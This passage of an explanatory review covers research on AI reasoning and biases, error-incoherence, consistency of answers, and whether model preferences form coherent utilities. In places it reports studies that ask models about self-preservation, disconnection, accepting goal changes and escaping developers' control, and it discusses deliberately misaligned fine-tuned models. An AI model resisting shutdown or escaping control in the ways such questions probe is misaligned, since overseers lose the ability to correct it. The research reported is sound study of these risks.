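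Kraishan then compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family, or with the same model when reasoning could be switched off. The size of the bias, regardless of direction, was 0.031 larger with reasoning (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074, p = 0.157). Scores without reasoning were around 0.25 in most families, so the interval allows an average reduction of only about 4%, which makes the null result fairly informative for these scenarios.

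It is less informative about long reasoning, because there wasn't much of it. Kraishan set a limit on the number of reasoning tokens (the words and word fragments a model writes) and recorded how many each model actually used:

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
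| Qwen3 | – | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Reasoning could not be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, and both often exceeded the lowest limit. GPT-5.1 wrote roughly one paragraph whatever the limit. Bias did not reliably fall in any model as token use increased, but these data cannot establish what effect ten thousand tokens would have had.

The loss-aversion scenarios have a different problem: Kraishan suggests that the models may have been choosing the option with the higher expected value. If so, the loss-aversion scores, which were the largest in the study, partly reflect sensible choices, and we shouldn't expect better reasoning to lower them. An earlier study by Knipper and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, did find that two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models, but they showed no comparable improvement on other biases.

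Instructing models to restate every number before answering seemed to reduce anchoring. The bias fell in all five anchoring scenarios, by an average of 0.015, or about 9% of the effect (p = 0.057). Five scenarios are too few to settle the matter, since even a fall in all five gives a p-value of 0.063 in a test that counts only the direction of each change. An equally small benefit from reasoning could also have gone undetected in these scenarios, so I would not conclude from them that restating the numbers works better than reasoning.

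### The order of two options

The order of a question's options should not affect the answer either. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. They measured the log-odds of choosing the first portfolio listed, then swapped the order and measured again. Suppose the log-odds are +2.5 in one order and +0.5 in the other. The position bias is half the sum, 1.5, and the preference between the portfolios is half the difference, 1.0. Because the position bias is larger than the preference, the model favors whichever portfolio comes first.

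In seven openly available models answering directly, position bias worked mostly as a tiebreaker. Position never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk (0 of 1,260 comparisons), but it decided 14% of choices in which a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the portfolios were about equally attractive.

Buchanan and Foster then asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Reasoning generally made the models more sensitive to the portfolios, so a larger position bias in log-odds does not necessarily mean that position matters more. Dividing the bias by each model's sensitivity to expected return corrects for this and gives roughly the percentage points of return needed to cancel the bias.

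| Model | Bias in log-odds, direct | Bias in log-odds, with reasoning | Points of return, direct | Points of return, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The bias grew stronger in all four models by either measure, and in Qwen3 it switched to favoring the second option. That switch may have little to do with reasoning, because Qwen3's direct responses also favored the second option when the researchers drew the pairs of portfolios at random. The researchers report no margins of error for the reasoning condition, and four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters are a narrow sample.

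Further training worked much better. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama to follow a specified attitude to risk and penalized answers that depended on order. In one version, the bias fell to −0.004. The network had enough capacity for a consistent mapping, but its original training had not produced one.

### How early the answer is settled

Reasoning would do little good if a model settled on an answer first and then wrote a justification. Kraishan cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models rationalized answers that came from cues their explanations never mentioned. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut finished reasoning off after 10%, 20% and so on, and had the model continue eight times from each cut. They called the answer recoverable once six or seven of the eight continuations got it right, depending on the model. By this measure, models wrote 52% to 88%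 of their reasoning after the answer was recoverable.

This is weaker evidence of early commitment than it sounds, because each continuation could include more reasoning. A student who has written the first line of an algebra problem may be almost certain to solve it without yet knowing the answer. A second test, which forced the model to answer at the cut, suggests that the model was often in a similar position. After 10% of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B had a recoverable answer on 70% of math problems but gave the right answer on only 34% when forced. On one problem, which was to add up 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on to −100, all eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50. The gap between the two tests had almost closed by 70% of the way through, so much of the reasoning in between probably helped the model reach the answer.

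The second half of the reasoning sometimes made a correct answer less likely. On the math problems, the share of Qwen3-32B's continuations that reached the right answer fell from 81% at the halfway point to 68% near the end. On harder science questions, the corresponding share for GPT-OSS-120B rose from 71% to 81%. More reasoning can therefore make a model's answer worse as well as better, so the model needs some way to determine when to stop.

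### Whether models reason longer on harder problems

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, studied this with puzzles in which two of several variables control an outcome. For example, if a light depends on two of six switches, there are 15 possible pairs. A solver can test one pair at a time against all the evidence, or use each piece of evidence to rule out pairs. If the light comes on when three switches are on, three pairs remain under a rule that both switches in the pair must be on, and nine remain under a rule that exactly one must be. Ruling out pairs is therefore much more efficient under the first rule.

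Models from DeepSeek and Qwen tended to test pairs one by one when there were few variables and to rule them out when there were many. They made this switch less often under the "exactly one" rule, and the Qwen models hardly made it at all. The models adapted without any explicit reward for saving computation. The evidence is somewhat noisy, since another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels 86% of the time, and puzzle size explained only a modest part of the variation.

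Reasoning also got longer as the puzzles grew, which is less impressive because almost any method takes more text when there is more to check. But DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed close to perfect, while that of direct responses from DeepSeek-V3 soon fell toward chance or below.

GPT-5.1 may have written so little on Kraishan's scenarios partly because an estimation question with an anchor looks easier than a puzzle with sixteen variables. If a model's quick judgment of difficulty helps determine how long it reasons, it will tend to reason too little on questions that are harder than they look.

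### Solving the steps but not the problem

Even long reasoning fails if the model can't combine its results. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had a strong model write a roadmap of intermediate questions for each of 354 math problems. Six other models tried each intermediate question separately. They also tried the full problem without help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the answers to its questions. A question counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in eight attempts.

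The researchers use the term "composition gap" for problems where a model could solve every intermediate question but not the full problem, even when given all the intermediate answers. These made up 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, or 24% to 37% after removing likely grading errors.

These figures overstate how common the failure is, because the researchers selected problems that a small Qwen model had failed despite solving the intermediate questions. They also left the final step out of the roadmap, since it would have given away the answer, and did not test it separately, so some models may have failed because that step itself was hard. When the researchers went back to 18 cases they had judged genuine, a different small model solved 16 of them at least once.

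On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate questions in all eight attempts, but it failed the full problem eight times even when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts.

The roadmaps themselves gave a clearer result. With the right roadmap, Qwen3-8B solved 17 of 38 competition problems that it had failed on its own. It solved five with a roadmap for some other problem or with general advice to work in steps. The drilling company similarly had both numbers but no rule for adding them.

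### Where extra reasoning helps

These experiments suggest that reasoning helps most when a model has a procedure to follow and can check its steps. For example, it can compare a written count with the letters, or test whether a pair of switches fits the evidence. Reasoning seems to help least when the faulty judgment also guides the reasoning. Each step in the earlier halving example used all the evidence, but a model that gives an anchor too much weight in a direct response may do the same in each sentence of its reasoning.

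Most of the models behind these results are small or about a year old, so the results don't mark a limit on what AI can do. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the best public models complete half of tasks that have checkable answers and take skilled people up to 27 hours. That month an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, and a computer checked the proof. Results are weaker where checking is harder. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard it expects of employees, and on research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts.

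Some findings fit the pattern less well. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the same procedure works for both. A 2024 follow-up tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The model did much better than its predecessors, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was likely. Newer models have since replaced both, but these results show that learned expectations can interfere even with a procedure in which every step can be checked.

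The car-wash study described earlier is an exception in the other direction, since more reasoning helped most of its models even though familiar associations may have misled them. But its questions about scientists depended on a definite fact that a model could recall and compare with its first answer, whereas a model has no such fact to show how far an anchor has shifted its estimate.

The length of reasoning could also explain part of the pattern. The models that failed to overcome biases often wrote only a few hundred tokens, and researchers have not yet compared checkable and uncheckable questions with reasoning length held equal. The roadmap experiment comes closest to isolating the role of procedure, because the same model attempted the same problems with good and bad roadmaps.

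Position bias shows that a procedure also has to be used. A model could judge two portfolios in both orders and average the results. In the example above, this would give a preference of 1.0 whichever portfolio came first. Buchanan and Foster did this themselves to remove the bias from their measurements. The procedure takes one extra query and no written reasoning, and a developer can build it into the software around the model.

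## Repeated sampling as a test of whether AI failures are consistent

Asking a model the same question repeatedly, word for word, shows how much its answer varies by chance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this variation to study how AI might fail as models improve. A model that makes the same mistake every time could be pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, but if it fails differently each time, no single goal explains the failures. The title comes from a 2023 essay in which one of the researchers conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

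### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts and ask how large the second part is:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers fall from that average. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

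In the simplest case, a model writes 30 fixes for the same bug, and each fix either passes a particular test (scored 1) or fails it (scored 0). If a share $p$ of the fixes pass, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals the pass rate, $p$. If 3 of the 30 fixes pass, it is 0.1, because the model fails consistently. If 27 pass, it is 0.9, even though the variance is 0.09 in both cases.

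The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question on four kinds of task:

- **Multiple-choice questions** came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge.
- **Coding tasks** came from SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software problems by taking a series of actions. The researchers ran all 500 tasks 30 times.
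- **Safety questions** asked models about matters such as self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their goals.
- **A synthetic task** had small networks imitate an optimization algorithm.

For each multiple-choice question, the researchers wrote ten prompts with different sample questions at the start and drew three answers from each prompt. The variance across the 30 answers therefore includes some inconsistency caused by differences between the prompts, as well as chance.

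### Longer reasoning, more scattered failures

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer. Bias can't be measured on open-ended safety questions because they have no fixed right answer, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. By this measure, the answers generally differed more when the reasoning was longer. In one of the most variable cases, a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two responses on almost every attempt.

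The difficulty of the questions could easily explain the trend, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so the models might have been guessing more. Hard questions don't necessarily produce scattered answers, though, because a model can give the same tempting wrong answer every time.

Hägele and colleagues addressed this by comparing attempts at the same question. For each GPQA question, they separated the attempts with more reasoning than the median from those with less, and they split the coding attempts by number of actions. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was about the same in both halves.

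Two groups of attempts can be equally accurate but differ in how much their answers vary. Suppose short attempts always get one question right and always give the same wrong answer to another, while long attempts get each question right half the time. Both groups are right half the time overall, but only the long attempts give different answers to the same question.

The split holds the question fixed, but the researchers did not control the length of each attempt. For some questions, short arguments may support only one answer, while a long derivation can go wrong in ways that lead to any of the options. Anyone solving such a question would give more varied answers after long reasoning, so the result might reflect the questions more than the models. On GPQA, the ten prompts could also have affected both the length of the reasoning and the answer.

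### Why a larger reasoning budget can still help

Hägele and colleagues also raised the models' reasoning budgets, which control how much a model may reason. This improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference between short and long attempts at the same question.

These results are compatible because an attempt can be long for different reasons. The model may be struggling, or it may have a larger budget, which gives it time to find and correct a mistake.

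*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) supports this explanation for some models. In DeepSeek-R1 and a model distilled from it, the length of the reasoning reflected trouble on that attempt, so it could be short on one attempt at a problem and long on the next. In Qwen3, length was more of a fixed tendency. But Hägele and colleagues found more scatter in longer attempts from Qwen3 too, so trouble on individual attempts is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

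Length itself can also reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the model R1-32B was right about 54% of the time when it used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, and 47% to 48% of the time when it used 12,000 to 16,000. The figures were similar whether the model wrote that much unprompted or the researchers forced it to. Larger budgets still helped in the other study, perhaps because they let the model continue if it needed to rather than forcing it to.

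The effect of reasoning length also depends on the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions a model could solve only some of the time. On these, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as that of a typical correct answer, or slightly shorter. A model's answers to these questions must vary, since some are right and others wrong.

Companies do not publish how budgets work, so it is unclear how they reduce scatter. Hägele and colleagues suspect that budgets lead models to backtrack and correct themselves more. As a sign of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and higher counts went with more error-incoherence on MMLU.

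Averaging several answers is a more reliable way to reduce variance. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change. For example, if the squared bias is 0.10 and the variance is 0.30, error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.03, the total error to 0.13 and error-incoherence to 0.23. Averaging works for questions but often not for actions, because an agent can't always undo an action, such as deleting a file, and try again.

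### Why the ratio rises with accuracy

The results for model size were less consistent. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest group. On the hardest group, it tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models showed no such rise on the hardest questions.

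In the synthetic task, networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. But the smaller networks missed the bottom because they strayed from the path, so their bias reflected a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. The networks used no random sampling, so variance here measured how much the results differed between starting points rather than between repeated samples.

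Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with using error-incoherence to compare models of different sizes. The main version for multiple-choice questions treats each answer as a probability of 1 for the chosen letter and almost 0 for the others, then averages the logarithms of these probabilities. This average gives nearly all the weight to the most common answer. If that answer is right, the measured bias is close to zero and the measure counts every mistake as variance. For a set of questions, the result is roughly:

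$$\text{error-incoherence}\approx\frac{\text{answers that differ from the model's most common answer}}{\text{answers that are wrong}}$$

Suppose three models each answer ten questions ten times. The small model gets five questions right in eight of ten attempts each, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five. The medium model gets nine questions right in nine of ten attempts each and is consistently wrong on the tenth. The large model makes only two mistakes in 100 attempts, both on questions it usually gets right.

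| Model | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the usual one | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 10 | 60 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 81% | 9 | 19 | 0.47 |
| Large | 98% | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The large model's answers vary least, but it has the highest possible error-incoherence score. Graham and colleagues ran made-up answers through the original code and got similarly odd results. Answers that were right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, while answers spread evenly over three options scored 0.940. Squared error has a related problem, because the error-incoherence of a single coding test equals its pass rate.

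Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They found the same on GPQA. Larger models therefore gave more consistent answers, even where variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

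Hägele and colleagues intended to measure that share. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, had already told critics in an online discussion that intelligence had a complex relationship with error-incoherence and that greater intelligence did not consistently reduce it, but that the link between error-incoherence and task length was extremely robust. An abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on a conference website calls the measure "incoherence", while the paper now calls it "error-incoherence". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues explain that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur.

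The narrower term is better because, in everyday language, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or works against its own aims. A poker player who bluffs at random may be playing perfectly, and a model that is right 98% of the time is not very confused. Even as a description of errors, the measure compares outcomes, not their causes. If 3 of 30 attempts at a bug fix fail a test, 90% of the error counts as variance, even if all three failed because the model took the same deliberate shortcut.

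This criticism weakens the finding about reasoning length less. Accuracy fell on questions with longer reasoning, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, but both the ratio and the variance rose. In the comparison of attempts at the same question, accuracy hardly differed. The evidence that failures are more scattered after longer reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become more scattered as models grow.

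### Contradictions on clear questions

Some variation in a model's answers is harmless, because the model may read an ambiguous question differently each time or have no preference between the options and pick at random. Graham and colleagues point out that GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison when other researchers added one to a set of forced choices. To limit both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions for which ambiguity and indifference are unlikely to account for inconsistent answers. One is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another is whether someone who finds a wallet may keep the cash and mail back the rest. Others are about the model itself, its tools and how it would respond to a chance to escape its developers' control.

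Each model answered every question 20 times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups so that no one could sincerely hold positions from two different groups. A consistent refusal, or a consistent statement that the question is unclear, counts as one position. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the spread is:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

The quantity $e^H$ converts the spread into an effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree, 1.22 if one disagrees with the other 19, and 2 if the answers split evenly between two positions.

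Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged about 1.06 positions. All 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers set reasoning to low or switched it off where possible.

The results were much worse for models with narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on one kind of material. Researchers use such models to study misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code was found to behave badly elsewhere too. The insecure-code model had an average spread of 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while GPT-4.1, the model it was made from, gave the same one every time.

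Another model was trained on individually harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier work had described it as adopting a Hitler persona because it often gave his details when asked about itself. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" It seems to have learned to bring up Hitler in many contexts rather than to consistently believe that it is him.

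Some of this inconsistency may come from general damage to the models. The insecure-code model scored 78% on a standard math test, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. But other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any measurable ability. Adding reasoning to the training examples reduced the contradictions in three models, though not to the level of the original model. In two models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored the original consistency, but the researchers ran only a few such trials.

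These findings are a good reason to doubt that a high rate of misaligned answers shows a stable misaligned goal, but they are weaker evidence that frontier models are coherent. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their clear questions resemble the ones developers train models to answer well, and a learned mapping should be most consistent on familiar questions.

### Contradictions that repetition doesn't reveal

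A network with no randomness can still give inconsistent answers, as the drilling company's mapping did when only the letterhead changed. If its answer for a given letterhead is wrong, it repeats that answer on every sample, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is zero.

To find this kind of error, researchers have to change the context as well as repeat the question. Graham and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with 20 factual questions, each in three versions. One version was neutral, and the others added an irrelevant detail, such as a threat or the offer of a tip. The researchers divided the total spread in answers into variation within each version and variation between versions. If a model always answered "yes" to the neutral version and "no" to the other two, the total spread would be 0.64 nats, all of it between versions.

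Frontier models varied very little by either measure. In models with a substantial spread, answers varied several times more within versions than between them. But the details were fairly transparent attempts to influence the model, and the questions had well-known answers, so the test provides little evidence about estimates for which a model has no ready answer.

Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, tested such estimates with census data. The US census divides areas called tracts into smaller block groups, so a tract's population must equal the sum of its block groups' populations. They asked models about 30 tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and, in separate queries, about the 89 block groups inside them. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, they also varied the amount of reasoning:

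| Reasoning effort | Typical difference between repeated answers | Typical gap between a tract and the sum of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Medium | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| High | 8.5% | 13.4% |

More reasoning made the answers more repeatable but not more consistent with each other. The increase in the last column is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign of a decrease. Random variation alone would have produced gaps of less than 5%.

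In a larger study, Shah and colleagues looked at 60 tracts that contain only one block group, so the tract and the block group are the same area. The prompts for each area gave the same location and land area but differed in the area type, code and description. Three models' estimates were 17%, 27% and 29% lower when the prompt called the area a block group. Each model's estimates were close to the true count under one label but leaned toward the other label's typical size when the prompt used that label. With the block group label, gpt-6.1-sol's median estimate was 1,228 people, which is close to the county's block group median of 1,218 but well below these areas' actual median of 1,526.

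Repeating the question did little to correct the errors. The average of 12 gpt-6.1-sol estimates of a tract's population was still typically off by about 20%. Adding up the model's estimates for the tract's block groups reduced the typical error to about 14%. The repeated answers shared a bias that averaging could not remove, while the block-group estimates added new information.

This resembles the letterhead example, but it does not prove that the models used cached answers. Someone who did not know that a tract had only one block group could reasonably expect the tract to be larger than an area labeled as a block group. Simple regressions that estimated each area separately produced similar gaps. The contradiction could therefore come from making a sensible guess for each query separately.

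*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also gave almost identical answers over ten runs when simulating people's survey responses, but changing the prompt affected how well the simulated responses matched real ones. Some of those changes may have given the models useful information, so a different answer was not necessarily a contradiction.

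Variation across repeated samples is still a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were more often correct on tasks where they took similar actions each time. Task difficulty explained part of this relationship. Among tasks of medium difficulty, the more consistent group was still 7 to 34 percentage points more accurate, though these groups were small.

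However, scatter between samples does not show where an error came from, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of caching. The system that samples its answers from the correct coin posterior caches nothing, but if the coin is fair, the system's most common answer is right and its error-incoherence is almost 1. The drilling company's mapping relies entirely on what it has cached, and its error-incoherence is zero.

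## Whether AI preferences and goals hold across contexts and long tasks

A model's preferences are consistent only if they hold across many different choices, so giving the same answer to one question every time is not enough. If a model would rather cure a disease than build a stadium, and rather build a stadium than plant a park, it should also choose the cure over the park. Researchers have tested whether models' choices fit together in this way, whether those choices stay the same when the model is working on something else, and whether agents stick to an assigned goal during a long task.

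### Fitting one ranking to thousands of choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. Outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented pairs in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

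They then fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because a model's choices vary, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on a score $z$, which is the difference between their average utilities relative to its spread:

$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}},\qquad P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(z)$$

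The function $\Phi$ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose every variance is 0.5. If a model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time, the average utilities in each pair differ by 1. Those of A and C then differ by 2, so the model should choose A over C 98% of the time. If it usually chose C over A instead, the utilities would fit its choices badly.

The fit improved steadily with model size. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would form cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models formed them in less than 1%. A simple classifier could predict the utilities from a model's internal activations, again more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more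 than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and that some are alarming. For example, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

If $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. A model with $a=1$ and $\Delta b=2.3$ has an exchange rate of ten. With the variances above, it would choose the Japanese lives 99% of the time if the numbers of lives were equal. A model with $a=0.2$ and $\Delta b=0.46$ has the same exchange rate, but would choose them only 68% of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a weak preference if the model's choices depend little on the numbers.

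### What happens when models can decline to choose

Forced choices also hide indifference, because a model has to pick an option even if it has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared GPT-4o's answers on two rating scales, using the same 11 countries as Mazeika and colleagues. On a four-point scale, where every answer favored one country, the model appeared to value some countries' citizens more than others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose neutral for every pair.

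The apparent ranking may have come from weak associations with the countries' names, which could break ties the same way each time. A utility function would still fit those choices well. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright, and a neutral option may prompt the same denial. Indifference to nationality also can't explain trading ten lives for one unless the model gives little weight to the number of lives. A more informative test would let the model choose between ten American lives, one Japanese life and no preference.

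Khan and colleagues also tested choices that did not mention values. Five models rated pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. On several of these values, ratings shifted greatly when the models were asked for an explanation first. On some, ratings also changed when the prompt described the model as a career coach or job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

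### Improving the option a model already prefers

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new choices. For instance, a model that prefers a ceasefire to a new library should also prefer a lasting peace to the library.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. People reviewed the ladders, GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order, and 100 ladders passed. They then tested 16 model set-ups, comparing every step with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times. A consistent model should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one when the alternative is the same.

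Only 59.5% of the seven-point curves met this standard. Yet when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They could identify an improvement, but their choices often did not reflect it when they compared the outcome with something else.

The standard is strict because one small dip is enough to fail, and about 77% of curves did show a statistically reliable trend across the steps. But the result conflicts with the idea that coherence simply grows with size. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and even with reasoning, it did no better than Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning.

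Ajayi and colleagues concluded that reasoning makes models more coherent. The table shows the six models they tested both ways.

| Model | Curves that never fall, direct | Curves that never fall, with reasoning | Curves with a reliable trend, direct | Curves with a reliable trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
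| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

With reasoning, more curves passed in every model except GLM-4.5, but fewer curves showed a reliable trend in all six models. This could happen because a flat curve also passes. A model that rejects every version of an outcome, however good, never reverses its choice. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning, and its average curve was notably flat. So some of the benefit of reasoning may come from models responding less to improvements rather than ranking them better.

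Indifference could explain some of the reversals. Ajayi and colleagues note that models usually chose the same option in nearly all 20 trials, which suggests firm preferences. But they had set the sampling randomness to zero, which makes a slight preference look as firm as a strong one. Swapping the order of the options partly guards against this, because position bias would often split the choices evenly when a preference is weak.

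Consistency also depended on the subject. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about freedom and religion, and that models reproduce the contradictions in what those people wrote.

### The same choice in a news article and a school essay

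In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. For example, saving a life generally ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. But 60.8% of outcomes reliably changed rank between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

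Exchange rates between outcomes were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because random error widens the gap between the highest and lowest of five estimates. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked models to compare countries on matters such as culture and democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a statistically reliable difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the sampling randomness, which is about the rate expected by chance. A model can therefore pass the usual checks, which reword the prompt, and still change its answers when its task changes.

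These changes are not necessarily contradictions. A video script is written in its presenter's voice, so the model may be estimating what that person would choose. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's own preferences from changes in its guess about what the user expects.

Shopping decisions raise the same problem. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models chose a premium product 248% more often when the prompt described the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one. That may be sensible, since people often want something better for a treat. But paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the rate by 36%, even though the product was the same. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third portfolio, clearly worse than one of the original two, could change how strongly models preferred one of those two, though the order of preference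 was fairly stable.

### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model's preferences work like goals, the model should try harder when success would bring about something it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices about countries, religions, animals and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

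The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the model had ranked that outcome among the highest, and in the other, among the lowest. Three other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

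| Versions compared | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
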